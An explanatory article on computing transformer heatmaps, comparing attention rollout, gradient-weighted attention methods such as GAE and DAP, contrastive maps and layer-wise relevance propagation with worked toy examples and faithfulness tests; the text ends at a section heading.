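# Gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation for transformer heatmaps

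## What does a transformer heatmap show, and what does attention rollout miss?

A transformer heatmap, or attribution map, is a set of scores for one prediction by a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models and many image classifiers. Each score represents the contribution of one piece of the input, such as a word or a small square of an image, to the prediction. The scores can be shown as colours over a photograph, for example as a red glow on a cat's face. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, want factory engineers to use such maps to check that a classifier relies on the actual defect rather than on a learned association between defects and certain locations.

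The network does not ordinarily output these scores. They must be computed separately, and two methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction. The methods that need the least computation use only the attention weights, which the network computes anyway. Attention rollout is the standard method of this kind. To understand what it leaves out, we need to know what else is inside a transformer.

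### The parts of a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images with the Vision Transformer (ViT). ViT cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, so a 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens. Video models use patches that also extend in time (Karim and Wildes, 2023, *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*). A learned linear map turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in the smallest ViT), and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

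Classifiers usually put an extra token, [CLS], which corresponds to no part of the input, in front of the others. Its vector starts out the same for every image, and each layer adds information from the other tokens. At the end, a small network called the classification head uses this vector alone to compute a number, or logit, for each class. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Explaining the prediction "cat" therefore means explaining how the [CLS] vector came to produce a high cat logit.

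Tokens exchange information only in the attention layers. From each token's vector, an attention layer computes three new ones by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well the two match. With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, all keys in K and all values in V, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

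O = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax exponentiates every entry and divides it by the sum of its row, so each row of A holds positive weights that add up to one. This matrix A is the attention map. Its row for a given token lists the weights with which that token reads from all the others, and the same row of O is the resulting weighted average of value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because they suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

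An attention layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value maps. Another learned matrix combines the heads' outputs. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, and the smallest ViT has twelve.

Transformers also use skip connections, layer normalisation and feed-forward layers. A skip connection (or residual connection) adds a layer's input to its output, so attention adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each token vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The original transformer normalises after each addition, whereas ViT normalises before each attention or feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer, or MLP, passes each token's vector separately through two linear maps with a nonlinear function in between. Attention and feed-forward layers alternate,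 with twelve of each in the smallest ViT.

Many heatmap methods also need gradients. The gradient of the cat logit with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the logit changes as that number changes. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these gradients in one backward pass.

### Attention rollout

The obvious heatmap is the [CLS] row of A in the last layer, but the vector at each position there no longer represents a single input token, because every earlier attention layer has mixed in information from other positions. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found this problem in a six-layer model they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the prediction should depend on "key". The raw attention weights differed visibly between positions only in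 the first couple of layers and were close to uniform in the higher ones.

Their remedy, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the attention maps of a layer over the heads, which gives a matrix Ā. Then it accounts for the skip connection. If X is the matrix of token vectors going in, and one ignores everything except attention and the skip connection, the vectors coming out are X + ĀX = (I + Ā)X, where I is the identity matrix. Abnar and Zuidema rescale this so that the rows again sum to one:

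Â = ½I + ½Ā

The last step multiplies these matrices through all L layers, with layer 1 next to the input:

R = Â(L) ⋯ Â(2) Â(1)

The [CLS] row of R, without the entry for [CLS] itself, is the heatmap. One can think of each entry as a sum over all the paths from [CLS] down to one input token, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. (The same paper proposes attention flow, a slower alternative that treats the weights as capacities in a maximum-flow problem.)

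Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write rollout with Â = I + Ā instead of ½(I + Ā). This doubles the matrix at each layer, so over L layers every score becomes 2ᴸ times as large, but the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

Suppose an image shows a cat next to a dog, and the model cuts it into two patches, one per animal. The model has one layer with one head. [CLS] attends to the cat patch with weight 0.6 and to the dog patch with weight 0.4, and its weight on itself rounds to zero. The [CLS] row of the rollout matrix, in the order [CLS], cat, dog, is (1, 0.6, 0.4) if rollout uses I + Ā and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) if it uses (I + Ā)/2. Either way, the cat patch's score is 1.5 times the dog patch's.

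Adding a second layer underneath shows why the multiplication matters. In this lower layer, the cat patch reads half from itself and half from the dog patch, while [CLS] and the dog patch read only from themselves. With the halved skip connection, rollout counts the vector at the cat position as 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. The cat patch's rollout score becomes 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, and the dog patch's becomes 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.275. The dog patch now scores higher than the cat patch, although the top layer's attention weights have not changed.

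### What rollout leaves out

In the single-layer example, rollout still gives the patches 0.6 and 0.4, whether the class to be explained is "dog" or "cat". Its formula contains only attention weights, which do not depend on the logit being explained, so its map is the same for every class. Chefer and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both point out that rollout is not class-specific in this sense. This may not matter much for an image with one object, but when the image contains a cat and a dog, the same heatmap has to serve as the explanation for two competing answers.

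To see the other omissions, the toy model needs value vectors. Let the cat patch have the value (2, −1) and the dog patch the value (−1, 3). Let the [CLS] vector start at zero, leave out the normalisation and the feed-forward layer, and let the classification head read the first coordinate as the cat logit and the second as the dog logit. The attention output is then 0.6 × (2, −1) + 0.4 × (−1, 3) = (0.8, 0.6), and it splits exactly into the contributions of the two patches:

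| | Attention weight | Contribution to cat logit | Contribution to dog logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat patch | 0.6 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Dog patch | 0.4 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The dog patch lowers the cat logit, but rollout still gives it a positive score because softmax weights and their products are never negative. Chefer and colleagues object that rollout can therefore add up contributions that should have cancelled each other, producing a high score.

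The table also depends on the size of the value vectors, which rollout ignores. If the cat patch's value vector shrinks to a hundredth of its size, the patch's contribution to the cat logit falls from 1.2 to 0.012, but its rollout score doesn't change. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in BERT, a language model from 2018. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, they write the output of a head as a sum of transformed input vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, and measure the length of each term. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Using 992 passages from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's transformed vectors are short, and tend to be shorter where the weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token contributes little to the head's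 output. They interpret this as a way for a head to do nothing. A map built from the weights alone would show the separator as one of the most important tokens.

Averaging over heads loses information too. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 could be the mean of two heads, one that attends only to the cat and another that gives the cat 0.2 and the dog 0.8. If the classification head doesn't use the second head's output, the dog patch has no effect on either logit, but the average still gives it a weight of 0.4. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that heads do differ when they measured how far across the image each ViT head attends. In the lower layers, some heads attended across much of the image while others attended to nearby patches.

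Attention rollout also leaves out the feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. A feed-forward layer can amplify one direction of a token's vector and suppress another, so information that attention brought to [CLS] may never reach the logits. Rollout includes the skip connection, but always gives it half the total weight, however long the token's old vector is compared with what attention adds to it.

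A different problem is that the rows of R can become nearly identical as layers accumulate. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) measures this with κ, which is half the largest distance between any two rows, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences of their entries. When κ is small, the [CLS] row is nearly the same as any other token's row, so it shows the general flow of attention through the model and hardly anything specific to the token that makes the prediction. Adding layers is not guaranteed to shrink κ, but it did in the models that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements.

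Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge much of this, warning that rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions. They also restrict their analysis to models in which every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, the design used in most language models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which biases rollout towards the start of the text unless one corrects for it.

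Jia and colleagues defend rollout as a fairly direct readout of the routing in the forward pass, with no gradient involved. That seems right, since rollout describes where [CLS] could have drawn information from. But it does not show whether that information counted for or against a class, so Biccari and colleagues use rollout as a diagnostic of attention and decline to call it a faithful attribution of the whole model.

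### How researchers test a heatmap

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map's scores match what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness should be kept separate from other qualities people may want in an explanation. They also argue that it should be treated as a matter of degree, because there may be no method that can meet a yes-or-no standard.

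The most direct check is leave-one-out (LOO), which removes one input, runs the model again and records the change in the output. Abnar and Zuidema call this "blank-out" and replace each word in turn with an unknown-word token, then measure the change in the probability of the correct class. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same idea as occlusion, where the output is the log-probability of a generated token.

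Even this check depends on how the patch is removed. In the toy model, setting the cat patch's value vector to zero lowers the cat logit by 1.2, as the table implies. Taking the patch out of the sequence lowers it by 1.8, from 0.8 to −1, because the softmax then gives the dog patch a weight of 1. LOO also misses redundancy. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, removing one changes little, so both look unimportant.

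Perturbation tests remove many inputs in order of their scores. Chefer and colleagues run two such tests on images. The positive test masks pixels from the highest score to the lowest, and with a good map the classifier's accuracy should fall sharply early on. The negative test masks the lowest-scoring pixels first, and accuracy should stay high for as long as possible. The result of each test is the area under the accuracy curve between 10% and 90% of pixels masked, so a low value is good in the positive test and a high value is good in the negative. Running the tests for the true class as well as the predicted one lets a class-specific method show an advantage.

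Deletion and insertion are closely related tests. Deletion is the positive test with the probability of the predicted class in place of accuracy. Insertion starts with an empty input and restores the highest-scoring parts first, and the probability should recover quickly. Removing tokens one at a time would take a forward pass for each, so *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) sorts them into at most 20 groups of about equal size, which limits the test to 21 passes. For text, researchers often call the change after removing the important tokens comprehensiveness, and the change after removing the unimportant ones sufficiency. *Contribution Weights* (2026) measures both by a language model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts the text.

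A known weakness of these tests is that the result can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. An image with a fifth of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, and blurring them instead may give a different result. Jia and colleagues therefore assign a faithfulness score to the combination of model, explanation method and type of perturbation, rather than to the method alone. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that methods can differ in how much information their attribution scores leave in the input during the test, which may unfairly disadvantage some of them.

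The remaining tests compare the map with human judgement. For images, Chefer and colleagues use 4,276 pictures from 445 categories in which people have outlined the object. They treat every pixel that scores above the map's average as highlighted, and measure how much the highlighted area overlaps with the outlined object. For text, they use film reviews in which people have marked the passages, called rationales, that justify a positive or negative verdict. They select the highest-scoring tokens, from 10 to 80 in steps of 10, and compute the F1 score for each selection. This score combines the share of selected tokens that lie inside the rationale with the share of the rationale that they cover.

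The overlap between a heatmap and an object's outline is easy to measure, but it is also easy to read too much into it. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the snow and score badly against the dog's outline. A map that always highlighted the most prominent animal would score well, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on snow, which an engineer would want to find.

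## How do gradients make an attention map specific to one class?

In the cat and dog example, rollout gives the cat patch 0.6 and the dog patch 0.4, whichever class one asks about. Gradient-weighted attention produces a separate map for each class by multiplying every attention weight by the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the weight:

A ⊙ ∇A, where ∇A = ∂yₜ/∂A

Here yₜ is the logit of the chosen class t, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

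### What attention times gradient measures

In the toy model, the cat patch's value vector is (2, −1), so raising its attention weight by 0.01 raises the cat logit by 0.02, a gradient of 2. Raising the dog patch's weight by 0.01 lowers the cat logit by 0.01, a gradient of −1. For the dog logit, the gradients are −1 for the cat patch and 3 for the dog patch.

| | Cat patch | Dog patch |
|---|---|---|
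| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gradient of the cat logit | 2 | −1 |
| Weight × gradient for "cat" | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Gradient of the dog logit | −1 | 3 |
| Weight × gradient for "dog" | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The products equal the contributions found earlier by splitting the attention output by hand. Most methods then clamp them, setting the negative ones to zero, so the map for "cat" becomes (1.2, 0) and the map for "dog" becomes (0, 1.2).

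In general, the product estimates what would happen to the logit without one attention weight. If aᵢⱼ is the weight with which token i reads from token j, the first-order Taylor approximation is

yₜ(with aᵢⱼ = 0) ≈ yₜ − aᵢⱼ · ∂yₜ/∂aᵢⱼ

so the product is roughly the amount by which the logit would fall. In the toy model this is exact, because the logit is linear in the weights. It can be far off when a later layer bends the response. Suppose the model capped the cat logit at 0.5. A small change to either weight would then make no difference, and both products would be zero, even though setting the cat patch's weight to zero would take the logit from 0.5 to −0.4.

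The approximation also holds the other attention weights fixed, so it estimates the effect of zeroing the cat patch's value vector (1.2), not the effect of removing the patch from the sequence (1.8).

Even so, the gradient captures much that rollout ignores, because backpropagation runs through everything between an attention weight and the logit, including the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the normalisation above. Heads whose output the classification head doesn't use have zero gradients, so they drop out of the map.

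### Grad-CAM on the last attention layer

Grad-CAM is an older method for convolutional networks. It uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, each of which is a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class logit over each feature map to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) applies Grad-CAM to transformers by using the heads of the last attention layer in place of the feature maps.

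In the toy model, averaging the gradient over the two patches gives the cat patch the higher score for both classes. For "cat", the average gradient is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which gives the map (0.3, 0.2). For "dog", it is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, which gives (0.6, 0.4). With one head, Grad-CAM can only rescale the attention map, or set it to zero if the average gradient is negative. To distinguish the classes, it needs several heads that attend to different patches.

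It also uses only one layer, where each position already holds information from many patches. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, tried another version, which treats each dimension of the token vectors leaving a late attention block as a feature map. On a ViT fine-tuned to recognise food, most of the maps seemed unrelated to the image, and the few good ones came from different layers for different images. They blame the loose link between a token's position in a late layer and the patch it started from, which is the problem rollout was meant to solve.

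### Gradient attention rollout and GAE

*ViTOL* (Gupta, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2022) puts the gradient-weighted maps into the rollout formula and calls this gradient attention rollout. The method averages A ⊙ ∇A over the heads, clamps the average and uses it in place of Ā in the I + Ā form of rollout. The remaining steps are unchanged.

Gupta and colleagues wanted to draw boxes around objects using a classifier trained only on class labels, and they changed both the classifier and the map. During training, an extra layer sometimes hides the patches with the strongest activations, so the model has to learn from the rest of the object. Their maps may therefore cover a whole animal partly because their model uses more of the animal.

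GAE, the method that Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the identity matrix, R = I, and goes through the layers from the input upwards. At each one it computes

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

where ⁺ stands for clamping. Since R + ĀR is the same as (I + Ā)R, this is gradient attention rollout again for a model that has only self-attention, apart from where one clamps. Hybrid rollout, an earlier method by the same authors, uses relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in place of A. Chefer and colleagues dropped LRP because it made little difference to their test results and requires special code for every type of layer.

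The two-layer version of the toy model illustrates what the multiplication does. In the lower layer, the cat position's attention is split equally between itself and the dog patch. The cat position adds 1.2 to the cat logit. Suppose 0.5 of this comes through the lower layer's attention, with 0.3 from the cat patch and 0.2 from the dog patch, and the other 0.7 comes from the cat patch through the skip connection. We hold the upper layer's attention weights fixed.

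After the lower layer, the cat row of R, in the order [CLS], cat, dog, is (0, 1.3, 0.2). The upper layer's clamped map for "cat" has a single non-zero entry in the [CLS] row, the 1.2 for the cat position. The final [CLS] row is therefore

(1, 0, 0) + 1.2 × (0, 1.3, 0.2) = (1, 1.56, 0.24)

Plain rollout scored the dog patch above the cat patch in this model, 0.275 to 0.225. GAE correctly scores the cat patch well above the dog patch, but its scores are no longer contributions to the logit. The cat patch contributes 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0. The dog patch contributes 0.2 through the cat position and −0.4 through its own, for a total of −0.2, but GAE gives it a positive score.

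Two things went wrong. Clamping removed the −0.4, and multiplying the two layers' products counted the upper layer twice. The lower layer's products were already estimates of an effect on the final logit, because the gradient had passed through the upper layer. The first-order argument justifies each layer's Ā on its own but not multiplying them, so the evidence for the multiplication has to come from tests.

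### Rules for models with two kinds of token

Many models have cross-attention, where one set of tokens attends to another. In a model that answers questions about pictures, for example, words may attend to image regions. Rollout as Abnar and Zuidema defined it has no rule for cross-attention, and GAE's main addition is to provide one.

With text tokens t and image tokens i, GAE keeps four matrices. Rᵗᵗ and Rⁱⁱ record how much tokens draw on others of their own kind, and start as identity matrices. Rᵗⁱ records how much text draws on the image, Rⁱᵗ records the reverse, and both start at zero. When text tokens read from each other, two of them change:

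Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + ĀRᵗᵗ

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + ĀRᵗⁱ

The second update is needed because a word that has already read from the image passes on some of what it found there. When text tokens read from the image, the updates are

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā R̄ⁱⁱ

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + ĀRⁱᵗ

where the raised ᵀ outside the brackets means the transpose. The last line covers image regions that have themselves read from the text. The rules for image tokens are the same with t and i swapped.

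The bar on R̄ stands for a normalisation. Gradients tend to make the attention part of R small, so the identity part would otherwise outweigh it. To prevent this, Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, divide each row by its sum and add the identity back. For example, a row (1, 0.03, 0.01) for the first token becomes (1, 0.75, 0.25). Every token's context then gets the same total weight as the token itself, even if attending to that context hardly affected the answer.

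Where to find the heatmap depends on the model:

| Model | How it uses attention | Where to read the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT (questions about images) | Self-attention over text and image in one sequence | [CLS] row of the single matrix R |
| LXMERT (questions about images) | Self-attention and cross-attention in both directions | [CLS] row of Rᵗᵗ for text and of Rᵗⁱ for the image |
| DETR (object detection) | An encoder for the image and a decoder that reads from it | Row j of Rᵈᵉ for detected object j |

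In DETR, e stands for the encoder's tokens and d for the decoder's. Each decoder token represents one possible object. The encoder never attends to the decoder, so there is no Rᵉᵈ, and the cross-attention rule that would use it does not apply.

Chefer and colleagues tested these rules by removing parts of them and using the DETR heatmaps as object masks. Average precision, which is higher when the masks match the objects better, was 13.1 with the full method. It fell to 11.7 without the normalisation and to 0.1 when each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it. The normalisation mattered less on LXMERT, where leaving it out made results on image tokens slightly worse in the negative perturbation test and slightly better in the positive test.

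The transposed factor (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ is hard to justify as a record of information flow. It assigns a word relevance from image regions that other words attended to, if those words had earlier taken in information from it, even when no information from the regions reached the first word. One defense is that the first word influenced what the others attended to. Removing both R̄ factors lowered DETR's average precision to 11.5, but because they were removed together, the result doesn't show whether the transposed one helps.

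### What clamping and averaging lose

After clamping, the dog patch scores zero on the map for "cat", as a patch of blank wall would. The map therefore doesn't show that the dog lowered the cat logit by 0.4, which would help explain why the model's confidence in "cat" was low.

Gupta and colleagues clamp partly to suppress background noise. Keeping the signs in a rollout would also let two negative links multiply into a positive one. If a link in the lower layer lowers the cat logit by 0.5 and a link above it lowers the logit by 0.4, their product is +0.2, so a path made entirely of evidence against the cat would count in its favour. Clamping avoids this by discarding the negative evidence.

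The order of clamping and averaging also matters. If one head's attention to a patch adds 0.5 to the logit and another head's subtracts 0.5, the patch has no net effect through that layer. Averaging first gives zero, but GAE clamps first and gives 0.25. Clamping first keeps a useful head from being cancelled out, but it can also give a high score to a patch whose effects largely offset each other.

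Averaging the heads is questionable because their first-order effects add together. In a model with twelve heads, the mean is a twelfth of the total, while the identity matrix for the skip connection keeps its full size. A path through two attention layers shrinks by a factor of 144. Averaging therefore gives direct paths more weight relative to longer ones, which can change the ranking of the patches.

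Averaging the heads also hides how they work together across layers. A head in the upper layer may use only the output of one particular head in the lower layer, but rollout then combines every lower head with every upper one. Gradients measure how much each head mattered to the logit, but they don't restore these pairings.

### Explaining a class against its rivals

A high cat logit isn't enough to make the model answer "cat" if the dog logit is higher still. For an explanation of the choice between them, one can take the gradient of the cat's probability instead of its logit. Eriksson and colleagues examined this idea while reproducing a method that Wang and Wang had published in 2022. The method subtracts the rivals' maps from the map φᵗ of the chosen class:

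φᵗ − Σ αₛ φˢ

The sum runs over all classes s other than t, and αₛ is the softmax over their logits, so classes with higher logits get more weight. If the map is linear in the gradient, the result is proportional to the map from differentiating the probability of class t. The toy model has only one other class, so its α is 1. The contrastive map for "cat" is (1.2 + 0.6, −0.4 − 1.2) = (1.8, −1.6), and the map for "dog" is its negative, (−1.8, 1.6).

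The constant of proportionality is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen class. With logits of 0.8 and 0.6, p is about 0.55 and the factor is about 0.25. If the cat logit were 10 higher than the other logit, the factor would be about 0.00005. The gradient vanishes when the model is confident because the softmax is almost flat when p is close to 1, so a small change to any attention weight barely changes p. Eriksson and colleagues point out this limitation.

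The shrinkage leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged in a single layer but not in a rollout, where the factor enters once per attention layer on a path, so paths through several layers shrink the most. Differentiating the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), avoids this problem because the gradient is then exactly the contrastive combination, without the factor. In the toy model, the scores 1.8 and −1.6 add up to the log-odds of 0.2.

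Eriksson and colleagues' contrastive rollout removes all the clamping and differentiates the probability. On a picture where the model's prediction was split between pad thai and rice, they found that this picked out the noodles and the rice in more detail than ordinary gradient-weighted rollout. On another, where one class dominated and several others had probabilities of around 5%, the two versions looked much alike. These comparisons are judgements about a few pictures. The product of the unclamped maps also has the sign problem described above, and it no longer equals the difference between the class maps, because rollout is not linear in the gradient.

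Their numerical evidence comes from a convolutional network that identifies birds. When they kept only the regions marked as positive for the second most likely class and blurred the rest, that class's probability relative to the top class rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. They note that a method that takes the gradient of the probability would be expected to do well when probability is the measure.

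### Models that generate text

A vision-language model that generates its answer one token at a time has no single [CLS] vector to explain. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, adapt GAE to such models by choosing one or more output tokens and differentiating their cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of each token. They clamp the gradient before multiplying it by the attention weights, which gives the same result as clamping the product because attention weights are never negative.

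They also add the identity matrix and rescale each row to sum to one at every layer, which keeps the product of many layers stable. They can restrict the product to the last K layers, which loses some depth but improves speed and stability. The row for an output position then gives scores for all the text and image tokens before it. Selecting several output tokens gives the gradients of their combined loss, so a map for one token requires selecting only that token.

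The sign of the gradient in the formula matters because a positive gradient of the loss marks attention that makes the chosen token less likely. In the toy model, the gradients of −log p for "cat" are about −1.35 for the cat patch and 1.8 for the dog patch, so clamping negative values to zero would leave only the dog patch. Sengupta and colleagues describe the map as keeping attention that is useful for the prediction, which requires the gradient of the log-probability instead. That gradient still shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1, so the added identity matrix takes up almost the whole row and the token is mostly connected to itself.

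They used the maps to study why models miscount objects in synthetic pictures. For textured objects, more detailed prompts increased the overlap between the map and the objects, but beyond a certain amount of detail the counting errors tended to grow again, so a map can highlight the right objects even when the model miscounts them.

### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, argue that weighting heads by gradients is too weak to make a map specific to one class. Their earlier method, GMAR, gives each head one gradient-based weight before the rollout. They measured how much the ranking of patches changes between the predicted class and the highest-scoring other class. The scores for both GMAR and plain rollout rounded to zero on all four sizes of ViT.

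Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP) brings in the gradient patch by patch. It first computes a Grad-CAM score for each patch and rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. These are the priors d, and [CLS] always gets 1. At every layer, DAP averages the raw attention over the heads, adds the identity to get Ã, and multiplies each entry by the priors of both tokens:

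T̂ᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ dᵢ dⱼ

It then divides each row by its sum and multiplies the layers together as in rollout. Jo and colleagues chose this pairwise form to favour links where both tokens matter for the class. But dᵢ is the same across row i, so dividing by the row's sum cancels it. They noticed this when a version with only dⱼ, the prior of the token being read, gave identical results. The simpler version is also safer to implement, because in the pairwise form the patch with a prior of 0 has a row of zeros, which cannot be normalised.

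The rest of the ablation suggests that most of the class information comes directly from Grad-CAM. On the ViT-B model, DAP scored 0.259 for class sensitivity, compared with 0.252 for an ordinary rollout with the priors applied once at the end and 0.262 for Grad-CAM alone. However, applying the priors at every layer made the map more compact, with the top tenth of the patches holding 36% of the total score instead of 28%.

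Applying the priors at every layer also made the intermediate maps agree much better with the final one, with a rank correlation of 0.865 against −0.134 for priors applied at the end. Jo and colleagues treat this as evidence of more consistent propagation, but some of the agreement comes from using the same priors at every layer. Their main comparison also reports a correlation of only 0.103 for DAP on the same model. If Grad-CAM picks the wrong patches, DAP will steer the rollout towards them at every layer.

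## How does relevance propagation work, and how was it first combined with attention?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit being explained as a fixed amount of relevance and distributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. It is designed to keep the total constant, whereas the scores from gradient-weighted rollout do not add up to the logit. Hybrid rollout combined LRP with attention maps, and Chefer and colleagues later simplified it into GAE.

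### Sharing out the logit

Bach, Binder and colleagues developed LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), two years before the transformer. They wanted to give every pixel a score, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it, with the scores adding up to the classifier's output.

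The procedure gives the output neuron of the chosen class a relevance equal to its logit. It divides this relevance among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the step until it reaches the input. If xᵢ is the activation of a lower neuron and wᵢⱼ its weight to neuron j above, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and its relevance is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

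The outer sum is there because a neuron that feeds several others collects a share from each.

Suppose the logit is 4, the sum of two contributions, 3 and 1. The two neurons behind them receive relevances of 3 and 1. One layer further down, the neuron with relevance 3 might have an activation of 6, the sum of contributions 2 and 4. LRP splits its relevance in the same ratio, into 1 and 2. The three scores, 1, 2 and 1, still add up to 4.

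To explain another class, relevance propagation starts again from that class's logit. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes this for text classifiers, where every input value gets a separate score for or against each class. When an activation function acts on one number at a time, all of its output's relevance can be passed to its single input, so the relevance doesn't need to be divided.

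Bach and colleagues define LRP by a requirement, which they compare to a conservation law:

yₜ = Σ R(L) = ⋯ = Σ R(2) = Σ R(1)

Here Σ R(l) is the sum of the relevances of all neurons in layer l. Any way of dividing relevance that satisfies this equation counts as LRP.

They also show that the equation guarantees little on its own. If two inputs contribute 5 and −4, the output is 1. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution gives the inputs 5/9 and 4/9. The sum is correct, but the input that lowered the output now appears as evidence for it. The proportional rule keeps the signs by giving the inputs 5 and −4. Under this rule, an input that works against a neuron's total receives relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's own.

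### The ε-rule and the positive-only rule

The proportional rule divides by the neuron's total, which can be close to zero. With contributions of 5 and −4.99 and a relevance of 1, the inputs would receive 500 and −499. The ε-rule adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

where zⱼ is the neuron's value before the activation function. With ε = 0.1, the scores in this example shrink to about 45.5 and −45.4. However, their sum is now 0.09, because ε has absorbed the other 91% of the relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, assume that ε is much smaller than the neuron's value, in which case the loss is negligible. A value that small also does little to stop the scores from growing.

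Biases absorb relevance too. If a neuron adds a learned constant of 1 to contributions of 3 and 1, its value is 5. When a relevance of 5 is passed back, the inputs receive 3 and 1, and the bias receives the remaining 1. The total is preserved if the bias is counted as an extra neuron, but the bias's share never reaches a token or a patch. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore point out that the input scores equal the logit only if all the biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to check that an LRP implementation is correct.

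The positive-only rule keeps only the contributions that are above zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₕ zₕⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 5 and −4, the first receives the whole relevance of 1 and the second receives none. Scores can't grow under this rule, because every share lies between 0 and 1. But the rule discards evidence against the class, as GAE's clamping does. The positive-only rule is the α = 1 case of the αβ-rule, which divides a fraction α of the relevance among the positive contributions and a fraction β = 1 − α among the negative ones.

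### LRP as a series of Taylor expansions

Dividing in proportion to contributions is natural for a weighted sum, but a network also contains operations for which "contribution" has no obvious meaning. Bach and colleagues describe a related approach that covers them. For any differentiable function f and a reference point x̃,

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If f(x̃) = 0, the whole output can be divided among the inputs, with each term of the sum serving as the score of one input. In a classifier, such a point is an image on which the model is undecided. x̃ should also be close to x, since the approximation gets worse with distance.

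Finding a suitable reference point for an entire network is difficult. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces the one expansion with many simple ones, one per neuron. An LRP rule can then be read as a Taylor expansion of a single operation, rescaled so that its terms add up to the relevance that arrived from above. Achtibat and colleagues write the general step as

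Rᵢ = Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ xᵢ · Rⱼ / (fⱼ(x) + ε)

where Jⱼᵢ is the derivative of output j with respect to input i at the reference point. For a linear layer, the derivative is the weight wherever one takes it, so this is the ε-rule again. For a nonlinear operation, the choice of reference point matters, and whatever the terms fail to account for acts as a bias.

The formula also connects LRP to gradients. If we take every derivative at the actual input and set ε to zero, dividing both sides by xᵢ gives the chain rule, with Rᵢ/xᵢ in place of the gradient. The relevance of any neuron is then its activation times its gradient. For the network's inputs, this is Gradient × Input, and for an attention map it is A ⊙ ∇A, which GAE clamps. LRP differs from these only where its rules depart from the plain derivative, for example by passing relevance unchanged through an activation function or leaving out negative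 contributions.

### Why skip connections are unstable

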